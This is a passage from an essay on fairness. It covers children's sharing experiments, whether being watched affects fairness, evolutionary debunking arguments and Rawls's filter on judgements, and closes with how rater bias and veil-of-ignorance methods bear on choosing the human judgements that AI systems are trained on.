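However, the share of children willing to accept losing a toss also seems to have grown. If winners were as honest as losers, children who tossed and would have accepted a loss rose from 29 per cent of the younger group to 39 per cent of the older one, while those who tossed and would have lied about a loss rose from about 8 to 14 per cent. The two increases are about equal after allowing for children who preferred the ordinary pencil. Some honest losers may have objected to lying more than to unfairness, but the coin task can't separate these motives because anyone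 who took the better prize after losing also had to lie.

### When the experimenter can't tell

Shaw and colleagues also ran two experiments in which children could be unfair without lying. The 120 children, aged 6 to 8 with 20 in each condition, again decided what to do with a fifth eraser when both recipients had two. The conditions differed in whether the experimenter would know that handing out the extra eraser made the shares unequal.

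| Experiment | Could the experimenter tell? | Who would get the eraser | Threw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, erasers in plain view | The child | 80% |
| 1 | No, another adult had secretly added one | The child | 25% |
| 1 | No, another adult had secretly added one | An absent child | 60% |
| 2 | Yes, erasers in plain view | The child | 85% |
| 2 | Perhaps not, erasers in envelopes | The child | 45% |
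| 2 | Perhaps not, erasers in envelopes | One of two absent children | 80% |

In the secret condition of the first experiment, the experimenter gave the child one eraser and the absent child two, then left the room. Another adult slipped the child a second eraser, saying "Shh, don't tell", so both children now had two. When the experimenter returned with the last eraser, she seemed to think giving it to the child would make the numbers equal. Only 5 of 20 children threw the last eraser away.

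This result may make fairness look more fragile than it is, because the secret both hid the unfairness and changed how the child's choice would look. Taking the eraser would look fair to the experimenter, while throwing it away would look strange, since she would think the child was choosing to have less. A child who cared about appearances therefore had an added reason to take it. The instruction to keep quiet may also have made children less fair, since they were somewhat less fair in this experiment even when the eraser would go to someone else.

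The second experiment avoids both problems. The erasers were in envelopes, so a child who took another could hope that the experimenter had forgotten the numbers, or could claim to have forgotten them herself. Nine of 20 children threw the eraser away, compared with 17 of 20 when everything was in plain view. Losing count doesn't explain the difference, because children in the same situation mostly refused to favour one absent child over another. But the experimenter had put the erasers in the envelopes herself, so some of the nine may have assumed that she remembered.

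(One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has faced questions about the data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Children Develop A Veil Of Fairness*, four of her colleagues state that she didn't collect the data for any of these experiments.)

With 20 children in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain, but other evidence supports the finding. Shaw and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which 6- to 14-year-olds were more generous when the classmate receiving the goods could see their decision. Those children may only have wanted to avoid upsetting the classmate, which is why Shaw and colleagues kept the recipients out of the room. A 2012 paper by Kristin Leimgruber, Shaw and others reported that young children are more generous when others are aware of their actions. Some of the Finnish children told the experimenters that they would take more if nobody were watching. This supports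 the idea that being watched makes a difference, although children who wanted to look fair would have had reason not to admit it.

Even in quite young children, the choice between fair and unfair procedures can't depend only on having an audience. In *Preschoolers consider (absent) others when choosing a distribution procedure*, Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2019) had 120 children aged 3 and 5 choose between a fair and an unfair wheel. Some chose in front of the children who had a stake in the result, some chose alone, and some had no other children to consider. The paper reports that preschoolers took others into account even when those others were absent. The children who chose alone may have expected the others to find out later, but that is a less immediate concern than having them in the room.

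### Friends, siblings and strangers

If children dislike partiality in general, they should also avoid favouring people they are close to. In a second experiment, Antfolk and colleagues asked 106 of the Finnish children to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. Fifty-two of the 63 children aged 6 to 8 gave everyone one eraser and threw the fifth away, as did 22 of the 43 younger children. Siblings, friends and strangers got about the same number of erasers.

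The children may have looked more even-handed than they were, because giving the fifth eraser to a sibling would have left them with less than the sibling. Antfolk and colleagues accept that a dislike of falling behind could have hidden a wish to favour family. The children in their study also divided things among everyone at once, which makes favouritism obvious. The Swiss children, who faced one partner at a time, were much less willing to give up a sweet when that partner came from another school.

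Group loyalty can also affect how children enforce fairness. A 2014 study by Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken, cited in Your Parenting Mojo's *How (and when) does my child understand fairness?*, examined how favouritism towards one's own group develops in children's punishment of selfishness. A child who considers group membership when deciding whether to punish fails the swap test, even though she has no share of her own to protect.

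Wanting to look impartial can lead people to treat their friends unfairly. *Being biased against friends to appear unbiased*, a 2018 paper by Shaw, Choshen-Hillel and Caruso, is about this bias. If Ana has a prize to award and her friend Ben deserves it, she may give it to a stranger so that nobody can accuse her of favouritism. This would also be partial, because she would be judging Ben by a harsher standard for being her friend.

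### Why fairness might pay

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) proposed that fairness evolved because fair people are more likely to be chosen as partners. Suppose that Ben and Ana can earn 12 sweets by working together, and he offers her 4. If Carla is just as good a partner and offers 6, Ana will work with Carla, and Ben will lose the 8 sweets he hoped to keep. He would also do badly by offering 10, since 6 would have been enough. If Ana contributed twice as much as her partners, she could hold out for 8, so competition for partners can favour equity as well as equality.

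This explains why people divide the results of joint work fairly better than it explains why children throw erasers away. A partner who destroys things isn't much use, and 8- and 9-year-olds tended to avoid partners who had wastefully refused an advantage. It also isn't obvious how refusing to give either of two strangers an extra eraser makes a child a more appealing partner.

Shaw's own explanation deals with that case directly. Prosocial World reports his suggestion that open favouritism starts conflicts, because people outside a new alliance may see it as a threat. Fairness would then protect people from being condemned for taking sides. Shaw thinks fairness can therefore conflict with returning favours. If Ben shared with Ana yesterday, and today she has one sweet to give to Ben or Carla, she would return the favour by giving it to Ben, but Carla may see that as favouritism. His explanation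 fits less well when the child herself would get the extra eraser, since keeping it doesn't ally her with anyone.

Antfolk and colleagues tested two other explanations, that children become fairer because it helps their relatives or because others will return the favour. If either were right, children should have given more erasers to siblings than to strangers, but the study didn't find this. They think their results fit better with the idea that children want to show they are desirable allies or avoid punishment for breaking a norm. But a single eraser-sharing task in a Finnish school is weak evidence about what natural selection favoured.

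A concern for fairness that evolved because it helped people's reputations can still be sincere, so the evolutionary story doesn't imply that fairness is a pretence. Evolution might even have favoured sincerity, because someone who is fair only when observed will eventually misjudge whether anyone is watching. But the eraser experiments compared how children behaved when the experimenter could tell that a choice was unfair with how they behaved when she couldn't, and they show that looking fair was part of some children's motive at the time.

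How much of the motive it was is harder to say. Suppose a child throws the eraser away when

f + r > v

where f is how much she cares about being fair, r is how much she cares about looking fair, and v is what the eraser is worth to her. Hiding the unfairness takes away r. If fairness were only a tool for looking good, f would be zero for everyone, and no child would give anything up in private to keep a division fair. The losers in Treviso who reported their losses are evidence against that, as are the children who threw away an eraser from a closed envelope, although honesty may explain some of the first group and caution some of the second.

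The children who were fair only in plain view may care only about looking fair (f = 0), or they may care about fairness but less than they want the eraser (0 < f < v). An experimenter could test this by offering them less and less attractive erasers in private. A child who cares a little about fairness should start throwing erasers away while she would still like to have one, whereas a child who cares only about looking fair should keep every eraser she wants at all.

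## Which intuitions about fairness deserve trust

A child may throw away an eraser because she cares about fairness or because an adult is watching, but neither motive settles whether throwing it away was right. The origin of a moral judgement can still matter to ethics, because some origins give people a reason to stop trusting the judgement. In a debunking argument, a philosopher uses the origin of a belief to argue that the belief is unjustified.

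### The debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process does not track the truth about the matter.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

His simplest example is someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe. Another is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

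Every belief has a cause, so finding a belief's cause isn't enough to discredit it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A causal explanation undermines a belief only if it shows that an unreliable process produced the belief and good reasons played no part. Even then, the belief may be true. Showing that Ben's belief in equal pay has an unreliable source doesn't show that equal pay is unfair, and Ana's belief in proportional pay may have an equally unreliable source.

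The argument is most powerful where people have no further reasons for an intuition. Suppose one person gets four sweets and another gets one, though neither has earned or needs them. If asked why this is unfair, most people can only say that it seems so. If someone discredits that intuition, these people may have no other reason to give.

### Judgements that favour the judge

In the typing experiment, Typists and Checkers got their roles at random and came to favour whichever rule paid them more, so their views were changed by something much like Kahane's coin toss. A random draw has no connection to the truth about fair pay, so the part of each rating that came from the role deserves no trust. A Typist who already had good reasons for preferring proportional pay can still rely on them.

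Kahane calls this kind of argument psychological debunking, because it appeals to a bias such as vanity or self-interest. Evolutionary debunking appeals instead to a bias produced by natural selection. Kahane quotes Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who argue that animals that care more about themselves leave more offspring on average. People would therefore feel they had a special reason to care about their own pain and death whether or not they had one.

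In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) lists several common judgements that natural selection could explain in this way, including the belief that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. She thinks selection influenced these beliefs indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might care about their own survival only so far as it helped the community, and might think it outrageous for a child to keep even one sticker.

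### Why impartial judgements are also at risk

But evolution can explain much of fairness too. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, describes how it might have started with monkeys picking parasites off each other. A monkey that grooms others indiscriminately will spend its time removing their lice while keeping its own. It does better if it can tell which monkeys return the favour, and Singer thinks crude notions of fairness and cheating could have grown from this. The theory that fair people attract more partners similarly explains why Ben might offer Ana half the sweets, without assuming that half is the right amount. If an evolved origin discredits Ana's feeling that her own interests matter more, it also seems to discredit the feeling that two strangers should get the same.

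Singer argues that evolution has left people with many unreliable moral reactions. For example, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger in front of it to save the five. Singer attributes the difference to an evolved aversion to killing at close quarters, and sees no moral significance in it. But he makes an exception for Henry Sidgwick's impartial principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Natural selection was unlikely to favour concern for all human beings as such, so Singer suggests that people arrive at this principle by reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, build on this idea to argue that the conflict between egoism and universal benevolence can be resolved in favour of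 impartiality.

Kahane has two main replies. The first is that reasoning can't justify a concern that was groundless to begin with. He imagines a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone might argue that, since his backyard is nothing special, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. Similarly, if evolution debunks people's concern for their relatives and friends, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it any better justified.

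His other reply, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014), is that impartiality, the principle that everyone's good counts equally, doesn't tell anyone what to do without an account of what is good for people. An obvious starting point for that account is the belief that pain is bad, but this belief is also among the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. Dividing stickers fairly has the same problem, because the division matters only if stickers, or the pleasure children get from them, are worth having.

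Singer's exception may also be less secure than he thinks. Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis to a possible debunking explanation of universal benevolence. Even if the exception holds, it covers only concern for the whole of humanity. Natural selection could easily have favoured a more ordinary kind of impartiality, such as treating two members of one's own small group alike.

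Street compares evolution's influence on moral judgements to letting wind and tide carry a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. She argues that careful reflection could not be relied on to correct the course, because people can examine a moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements. If evolution distorted most of them, people would be checking unreliable judgements against other unreliable ones.

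Street argues against realism about value, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist could claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped such truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that moral judgements lead to useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us is useful in this way whether or not it is true. She concludes that realism leads to an implausible scepticism, so people should give up realism rather than their values.

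Kahane thinks evolutionary debunking could undermine all moral beliefs, some of them, or none. It would undermine none if there were no independent moral truths that our evolved beliefs could fail to match. If it undermines only some, he expects it to undermine very many, including some of the most basic. He thinks it utterly implausible that people can use the argument against their opponents' intuitions while leaving their own intact.

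This last claim is perhaps too strong. Kahane allows that if evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, and people could roughly tell how much, they should lower their confidence in each belief accordingly. But telling how much evolution influenced beliefs about fairness would take much better evidence than anyone has. Kahane says that evolutionary debunking depends on claims that the beliefs, or at least strong dispositions towards them, are innate. Nobody has established this even for the refusal to accept less than another child, which appeared in all seven societies, because children could have learned it from experience.

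### Leaving out judgements made with something to gain

John Rawls (1999) proposes a more modest filter in *A Theory of Justice*. He tests principles of justice against people's "considered judgments", the ones most likely to show their sense of justice without distortion. He sets aside those made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or "when we stand to gain one way or the other".

This would exclude the ratings of both Typists and Checkers. Checkers end up with less money, but they also gain if their preferred rule wins. A bystander's rating would count if it met the other conditions.

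Rawls gave a longer list in his 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the decision and must not stand to gain from it personally. He must look carefully into the facts, give everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side, and feel certain of his verdict. Competent judges at other times and places must have reached the same verdict in similar cases. Finally, he must reach his verdict without consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls wants to use such verdicts to test principles, and a verdict reached by applying a principle would be bound to agree with it.

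Another of the 1951 conditions is that the case must involve a real conflict of interests. That would exclude much of the evidence from psychology, such as people's views about fair pay for seven hours of imaginary work. Rawls wanted judgements about problems that people have had a chance to think about in ordinary life. His list in *A Theory of Justice* omits this condition.

Rawls's method for deciding which judgements to trust does not depend on whether fairness is innate. He says that questions about the actual causes of considered judgements are interesting but irrelevant to his method. If psychologists discovered that 4-year-olds have an innate preference for equal shares, or that they learn it entirely from their teachers, Rawls would still keep and discard the same judgements, because he sorts them by the conditions under which people make them.

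The filter does rest on one causal claim, that having something to gain distorts judgement. Researchers can test this claim on people today by randomly giving them different stakes, but they can't run a similar experiment on human evolution.

Singer objects that testing moral theories against existing judgements defers too much to whatever people grew up believing. He suggests, for instance, that many people's views on abortion and euthanasia still reflect two thousand years of Christian influence, even if they no longer accept Christianity's authority. Bystanders in Boston and in a Shuar village may likewise disagree about whether a child should destroy five candies to avoid an unequal split. The 1951 rule that verdicts must be stable across times and places would exclude both views, but not a bias that bystanders everywhere share.

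Rawls has a partial answer. When a considered judgement conflicts with an otherwise convincing principle, people may revise either one until the two fit. He calls the result reflective equilibrium. Singer replies that if people may revise every judgement they started with, the method hardly constrains them. Both points seem right. Removing self-interest deals with one well-documented source of error, but people still need arguments to find the others.

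### The impartial spectator

The person who has to judge what is fair is often one of the parties and can't leave the decision to somebody else. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith advises such a person to imagine how their conduct would look to an impartial spectator, a well-informed onlooker with no special tie to either side. Smith observes that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified to sacrifice all those lives to save his finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this horror, and that the man feels it because he has learned to see himself from outside, as one person among many.

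Rawls discards a judgement when the judge has something to gain, while Smith tries to correct it. Rawls also uses something close to Smith's method in his 1951 paper, where a competent judge has to imagine each conflicting interest as his own and consider it with the same care.

Unfortunately, people seem to imagine a spectator who leans towards their side, as they did when guessing what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage or what a judge would award after an accident. Smith knew that people deceive themselves in this way. He thought they could resist it by following general rules, which they form by noticing what they approve and disapprove of in other people's conduct. In effect, he wanted people to decide third-party cases first and then stick to those decisions when their own interests were involved. (Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance serves a similar purpose by hiding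 which position will be one's own.)

### When keeping more is permitted

Many philosophers think some self-preference is legitimate, although it has looked like an error so far. One possible example is a child who keeps three of her own four stickers, which is roughly what the 5- and 6-year-olds in the Boston museum did.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), defends what he calls an agent-centred prerogative. It permits each person to give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to a limit. Suppose that a child's first sticker is worth 4 to her, her second 3, her third 2 and her fourth 1, and that the same is true of the other child. Someone who counted both children equally would divide the stickers two and two, because the third sticker is worth only 2 to its owner and would be worth 3 to the other child as his second. But if the owner may multiply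 her own interests by M, she may keep the third sticker when

2M ≥ 3, that is, when M ≥ 1.5

She may keep the fourth as well only when

M ≥ 4

because it is worth 1 to her and would be worth 4 to a child who has none. With M at 2, she may keep three stickers but not all four. The values are invented, but they show how a prerogative can excuse moderate self-preference without excusing every kind.

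Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion from a concern with integrity. He thought that people build their lives around their own projects and commitments, and that a morality that tells them to drop these whenever the total good requires it cuts them off from their own actions. This argument gives little support to a child who wants to keep four stickers she was handed a minute ago, though it would give more if she had spent a year collecting them.

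The prerogative doesn't conflict with Rawls's filter, which restricts who may judge but not what they may conclude. A bystander with nothing to gain can decide that owners may keep somewhat more than half. The child also passes the swap test if she would let another owner do the same. But the filter does rule out relying on her own judgment that keeping three is fine.

The museum children didn't obviously claim a prerogative, since even the youngest said that they should give away nearly half. But a child can think that she should give two stickers because it would be kind, and also that nobody could blame her for giving one. Asking children whether it would be *all right* for another owner to keep three would show whether they think giving two is required or only kind, and they would have nothing to gain from their answer.

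A defender of evolutionary debunking could answer that evolution would lead people to believe in just this sort of permission. Kahane agrees that the belief in giving priority to one's own good plausibly has an evolutionary basis. He thinks it is a better target for debunking than strict egoism, the view that people have reason to promote *only* their own good, since thorough egoists would probably have done badly in small communities. But by his other arguments, someone who rejects the prerogative because it evolved still has to explain why the same objection doesn't defeat the belief that pleasure is good, which gives the stickers their value.

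### What the person with less can tell a bystander

If people discount everything an interested party says, they remove bias but also lose information. When one child gets three stickers and another gets one, the child with one may know that the other promised him two, or that he gave her some of his own last week. A bystander who sees only the split can't know this.

Under Rawls's conditions, the parties to a conflict can supply facts and explain what is at stake for them while somebody else gives the verdict. The judge has to hear everyone's side and needs what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, which comes partly from direct experience. Someone who has often been left out may understand better than a bystander what that is like.

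The mere fact that someone complains is also evidence, though how much depends on how often people in that position complain when they have been treated fairly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a division is unfair after a complaint are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(complaint if unfair) / P(complaint if fair)

Suppose that children with the smaller share complain about 90 per cent of unfair divisions and 60 per cent of fair ones. A complaint from one of them then multiplies the odds that the division is unfair by only 1.5, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 60 per cent. Now suppose that children with the larger share complain about 20 per cent of unfair divisions and 2 per cent of fair ones. A complaint from one of them multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a 50 per cent probability to about 91 per cent.

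These numbers are also invented, but the inequity game suggests that the difference is real, since young children refused the smaller share far more readily than the larger one. With these numbers, silence from the child with more is almost no evidence that the division was fair, since she would usually be silent anyway, but silence from the child with less is fairly good evidence, unless he was afraid to speak.

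If the child with one sticker says only that the other child has three, the bystander learns little, because she can already see that. But if he says he was promised two, she can check his claim, and the owner may no longer be entitled to keep the third sticker. The owner might also add something, such as that she is saving one for her brother. In the Boston museum, the child who would receive the stickers was absent and unknown, so neither the children nor the researchers could hear his side.

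## Which human judgements a machine should learn from

If one child has three stickers and another has one, a bystander can question both children before judging whether that is fair. But people who build an AI system usually have to decide in advance whose judgements to collect and in what form. The form can change the answer as much as the choice of people.

### Choices, ratings and written principles

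Human judgement gets into AI systems in three main ways. Some systems learn from observed choices, by inferring which goals would explain what people do. Others learn from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Developers can also write principles down. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written "constitution" and learns from the revised versions. Further training then rewards answers that fit the constitution.

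A system that inferred values from the choices of 3- and 4-year-olds in the Boston museum would learn to give away an eighth of its stickers, while one that asked children of that age what they should give would learn to give nearly half. Both would have learned correctly from their data, but what a child gives depends on how much she wants the stickers as well as on what she thinks is right.

A more sophisticated system could try to correct for how much children want the stickers, but it couldn't work that out from their choices alone. Children's choices also depend on the situation. Three-year-olds evened up the marbles three times as often after working together as after working side by side, so a system that learned from only one of these situations would misjudge how children share in the other.

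Ratings are closer to what people believe is fair, but they are biased by any stake the rater has. If Typists and Checkers had rated the two ways of dividing their pay, a system would have learned opposite lessons from the two groups. Written principles tend to capture what people will say in general terms, which is often too vague to settle a particular case. A model can't work out from "Divide things fairly" whether Ana should get 6 or 8 of the 12 sweets after raking twice as many leaves as Ben. "Divide things in proportion to work" would give her 8, but Ana may have written that principle because it favours her.

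### When people know they are training an AI

People may also choose differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which either another person or an AI proposed how to split the money. The five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to propose splits. They changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. Teaching it meant giving up reward, as the title of their earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, indicates.

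Treiman and colleagues treat this as a problem for developers who assume that training data shows how people normally behave. But it might be an improvement for specifying values, because someone who gives up a dollar to teach a machine to be fair shows the developer something about her standard of fairness, and she pays to do so, unlike the children who only said they should share half.

However, participants in this game receive offers, so they may refuse a stingy one simply because they dislike getting less. Letting them train an AI that sometimes offered them too much would be more informative. Refusing those offers as well would suggest that they were applying an impartial standard, though they might still be trying to impress the researchers. WashU reported in 2024 that Treiman was running follow-up experiments on people's motives.

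Participants who had trained an AI also kept their new behaviour when they later repeated the task, knowing that it would not train anything. If a developer went back to them for a sample of ordinary choices, those choices would partly reflect the first round of data collection.

### Raters who have a side

A stylised example shows what happens when raters have a stake. A tenant and a landlord both claim a deposit of 100, and the impartial answer is 50 for the tenant. Every rater is a tenant or a landlord and leans 10 points towards their own side, so tenants say 60 and landlords say 40. If a fraction p of the raters are tenants, the average answer is

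60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p

With equal numbers of tenants and landlords, this gives 50. With 80 per cent tenants, it gives 56.

More data doesn't correct this. If individual answers also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 raters has a typical random error of 2 points, and the average of 10,000 raters has a typical random error of 0.2 points. The larger sample only makes the developer more confident in 56.

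Asking raters to pick the better of two answers could make things worse. When they compare 60 with 50, tenants pick 60 and landlords pick 50, so 60 wins with 80 per cent of the votes. It also beats 40. A system that always gave the winning answer would therefore settle on 60, and it would do the same if only 51 per cent of the raters were tenants. (Real raters disagree with others on their own side, so the jump from 50 to 60 would be less abrupt.)

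A developer could give landlords and tenants equal weight, but the average would be 50 only if both sides leaned equally far. If landlords leaned by 4 points and tenants by 10, the average would be 53. In the dispute over teachers' salaries, background information raised what the teachers' side thought was fair but made no reliable difference to the board's side, so the developer has reason to worry about unequal leans. The developer also has to know which side each rater is on, and a rater can be a tenant in one city and a landlord in another.

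Raters with no stake would say 50, but they may not know enough. Suppose the tenant paid for a new boiler, so the impartial answer is 70, but only people who have been through such disputes think to ask about repairs. Raters with no stake would still say 50. Informed tenants would say 80 and informed landlords 60, so a group with 80 per cent tenants would average 76. The biased group's average would be off by 6 points, and the unbiased raters' answer by 20. Letting the parties supply the facts and outsiders give the verdict, as under Rawls's conditions, could avoid both errors.

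### An AI that harvests trees

When everyone has a stake, a developer can instead try to hide from people which side they are on. Rawls's veil of ignorance does this by having people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Iason Gabriel proposed using it to choose principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He and other researchers at DeepMind later tested the idea in five online experiments with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023).

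Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four that had an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, though in most of the experiments participants thought they were human. The four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow the principle of collecting trees for the players most disadvantaged at the start or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players whose fields were already dense. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others learned it only afterwards.

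The table compares people behind the veil with people who knew their field. The last column covers people whose chosen principle helped them in the first round but would no longer help them in a new field.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping the same principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
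| 2 | 890 | Larger sample, plan fixed in advance | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game, plan fixed in advance | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No reliable difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 50 per cent of people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would. The first experiment's odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

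These results also show a limit to balancing raters. In the real-time version, one principle mainly helped the two poorer fields and the other the two richer ones. If everyone who knew their field had chosen selfishly, the vote would have split about evenly, whatever they thought was fair, but behind the veil most people chose to help the worst-off.

Rawls predicted that people behind a veil would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. People might protect the worst-off only because they are cautious about getting a poor field themselves. Weidinger and colleagues therefore measured attitudes to risk, which accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first experiment. Political orientation accounted for 2.5 per cent on a liberal-conservative scale and 1.0 per cent on a left-right one. Whether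 people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent.

This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. People explained their choice after making it, as the children with the stickers did, and someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" will naturally talk about fairness. The choice is less likely to shape answers to a general questionnaire about risk. The fourth experiment also complicates the fairness explanation, because people behind the veil still tended to favour the worst-off when they knew the other players were bots, which can't be treated unfairly in any ordinary sense. Some may have wanted to insure themselves against being the worst-off, or carried over a habit from dealing with people.

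The wording may also matter. When the principles had neutral labels and participants saw only charts of the results, Weidinger and colleagues found no reliable effect of the veil on which principle people chose, though this last experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, wrote that people behind the veil preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five versions. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the veil made a difference in all five.

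Rawls also expected people to stand by their choice once the veil was lifted. In the second experiment, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of those who chose from behind the veil would make the same choice again when it no longer favoured them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29 per cent for those behind the veil and 33 per cent for those who had known their field.

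The veil didn't necessarily make anyone more committed to their principle. People who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst-off because they themselves would benefit, which would explain why many of them changed their minds. The second choice was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping the same principle. Still, a developer who wants principles that people won't abandon when their circumstances change would have some reason to prefer those chosen behind the veil.

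It is less clear that people would choose to help the worst-off if they had more options. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which groups behind a veil of ignorance discussed four principles. Of 27 groups, 25 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles, as well as a principle of equal benefits for everyone. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call their work a proof of concept and say that experiments can't replace democratically legitimate ways of choosing principles.

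### Imagined ignorance and uninvolved planners

In the harvesting game, people really didn't know which field they would get. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* connects Rawls's veil of ignorance with research on deliberate ignorance, in which people choose not to know something. But raters can't choose to forget their age or income, so outside the laboratory they usually have to imagine not knowing them.

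A 2021 experiment on allocating ventilators suggests that imagining an equal chance of being either person affected can work. Americans recruited online during the pandemic read about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. Some participants first imagined being equally likely to be either patient and said what they would selfishly want. Giving the ventilator to the older patient would mean a 50 per cent chance of 15 more years, or 7.5 years on average, while giving it to the younger one would mean a 50 per cent chance of 55 more years, or 27.5 on average.

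Everyone then said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people in the main analysis, 61 per cent of those who had done the exercise said yes, compared with 53 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference was much larger among people aged 60 and over (62 per cent compared with 33 per cent), though there were only 110 of them. After the exercise, a person's age no longer made a reliable difference to the answer.

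Older people may object partly out of self-interest, but they may also care more about waiting one's turn, and the exercise could have distracted them from that by making them think about odds and years. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers make it less likely that distraction is the whole explanation. In a dilemma about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger, people were more willing to sacrifice the passenger after imagining a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian than after imagining a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Both exercises involved the same arithmetic, but only the first asked people to imagine an equal chance of being each person.

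The ventilator dilemma can't distinguish between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. A patient who dies at 25 has had much less life than one who dies at 65, so in that sense the younger patient is also the worst-off. People behind the veil may therefore have been helping the worst-off in both experiments.

An uninvolved planner is also impartial, because she has nothing to gain from her decision. Yet Schokkaert and Tarroux report that her verdicts often differ from those of someone behind a veil, which suggests that impartiality isn't all that matters. In one study, people compared distributions of income across five regions of an imaginary country, either as outside observers or as someone with an equal chance of living in each region. The observers were generally more likely to agree that moving income from a richer region to a poorer one was an improvement, although students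 in Israel didn't follow the pattern. In a survey of 300 people in the Barcelona area, outside observers attached more importance to preventing deaths than people behind a veil did.

People choosing behind a veil of ignorance and planners choosing for others don't always differ much. In an experiment with students in Hannover, choices were consistent with favouring transfers from richer to poorer in 58 per cent of comparisons behind a veil and 62 per cent for planners. But someone behind a veil is choosing a gamble for herself, so her taste for risk can affect her choice, whereas a planner takes no risk. An informed outsider therefore seems to be the better judge of a dispute between two people. The veil is more useful when an AI system will affect everyone, so that there are no outsiders.

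Both methods can leave out facts that people consider relevant. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, nearly everyone cares whether an income difference comes from effort or luck. In the harvesting game, players got the dense fields by luck. If some players had spent a year planting their trees, participants might have been less willing to send the assistant elsewhere.

### Who chooses the procedure?

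A system could absorb people's prejudices if it learns from their intuitions about particular cases, or impose a philosopher's favourite theory on everyone else if it starts from that. Gabriel instead looks for a fair procedure for choosing its values. He thinks it may be too early to speak of a consensus about values for AI, so he asks what people would agree to if nobody could impose their view on anyone else. People behind a veil of ignorance might choose different principles for a personal assistant than for other kinds of AI, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

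*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. It describes efforts to get these principles from representative samples of society or from the communities that the technology affects most. The two groups could give different answers, since the most affected communities know more about the effects but also have more at stake. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about whether Rawls's own principles govern private corporations at all, so it is unclear how far they apply to companies that build AI.

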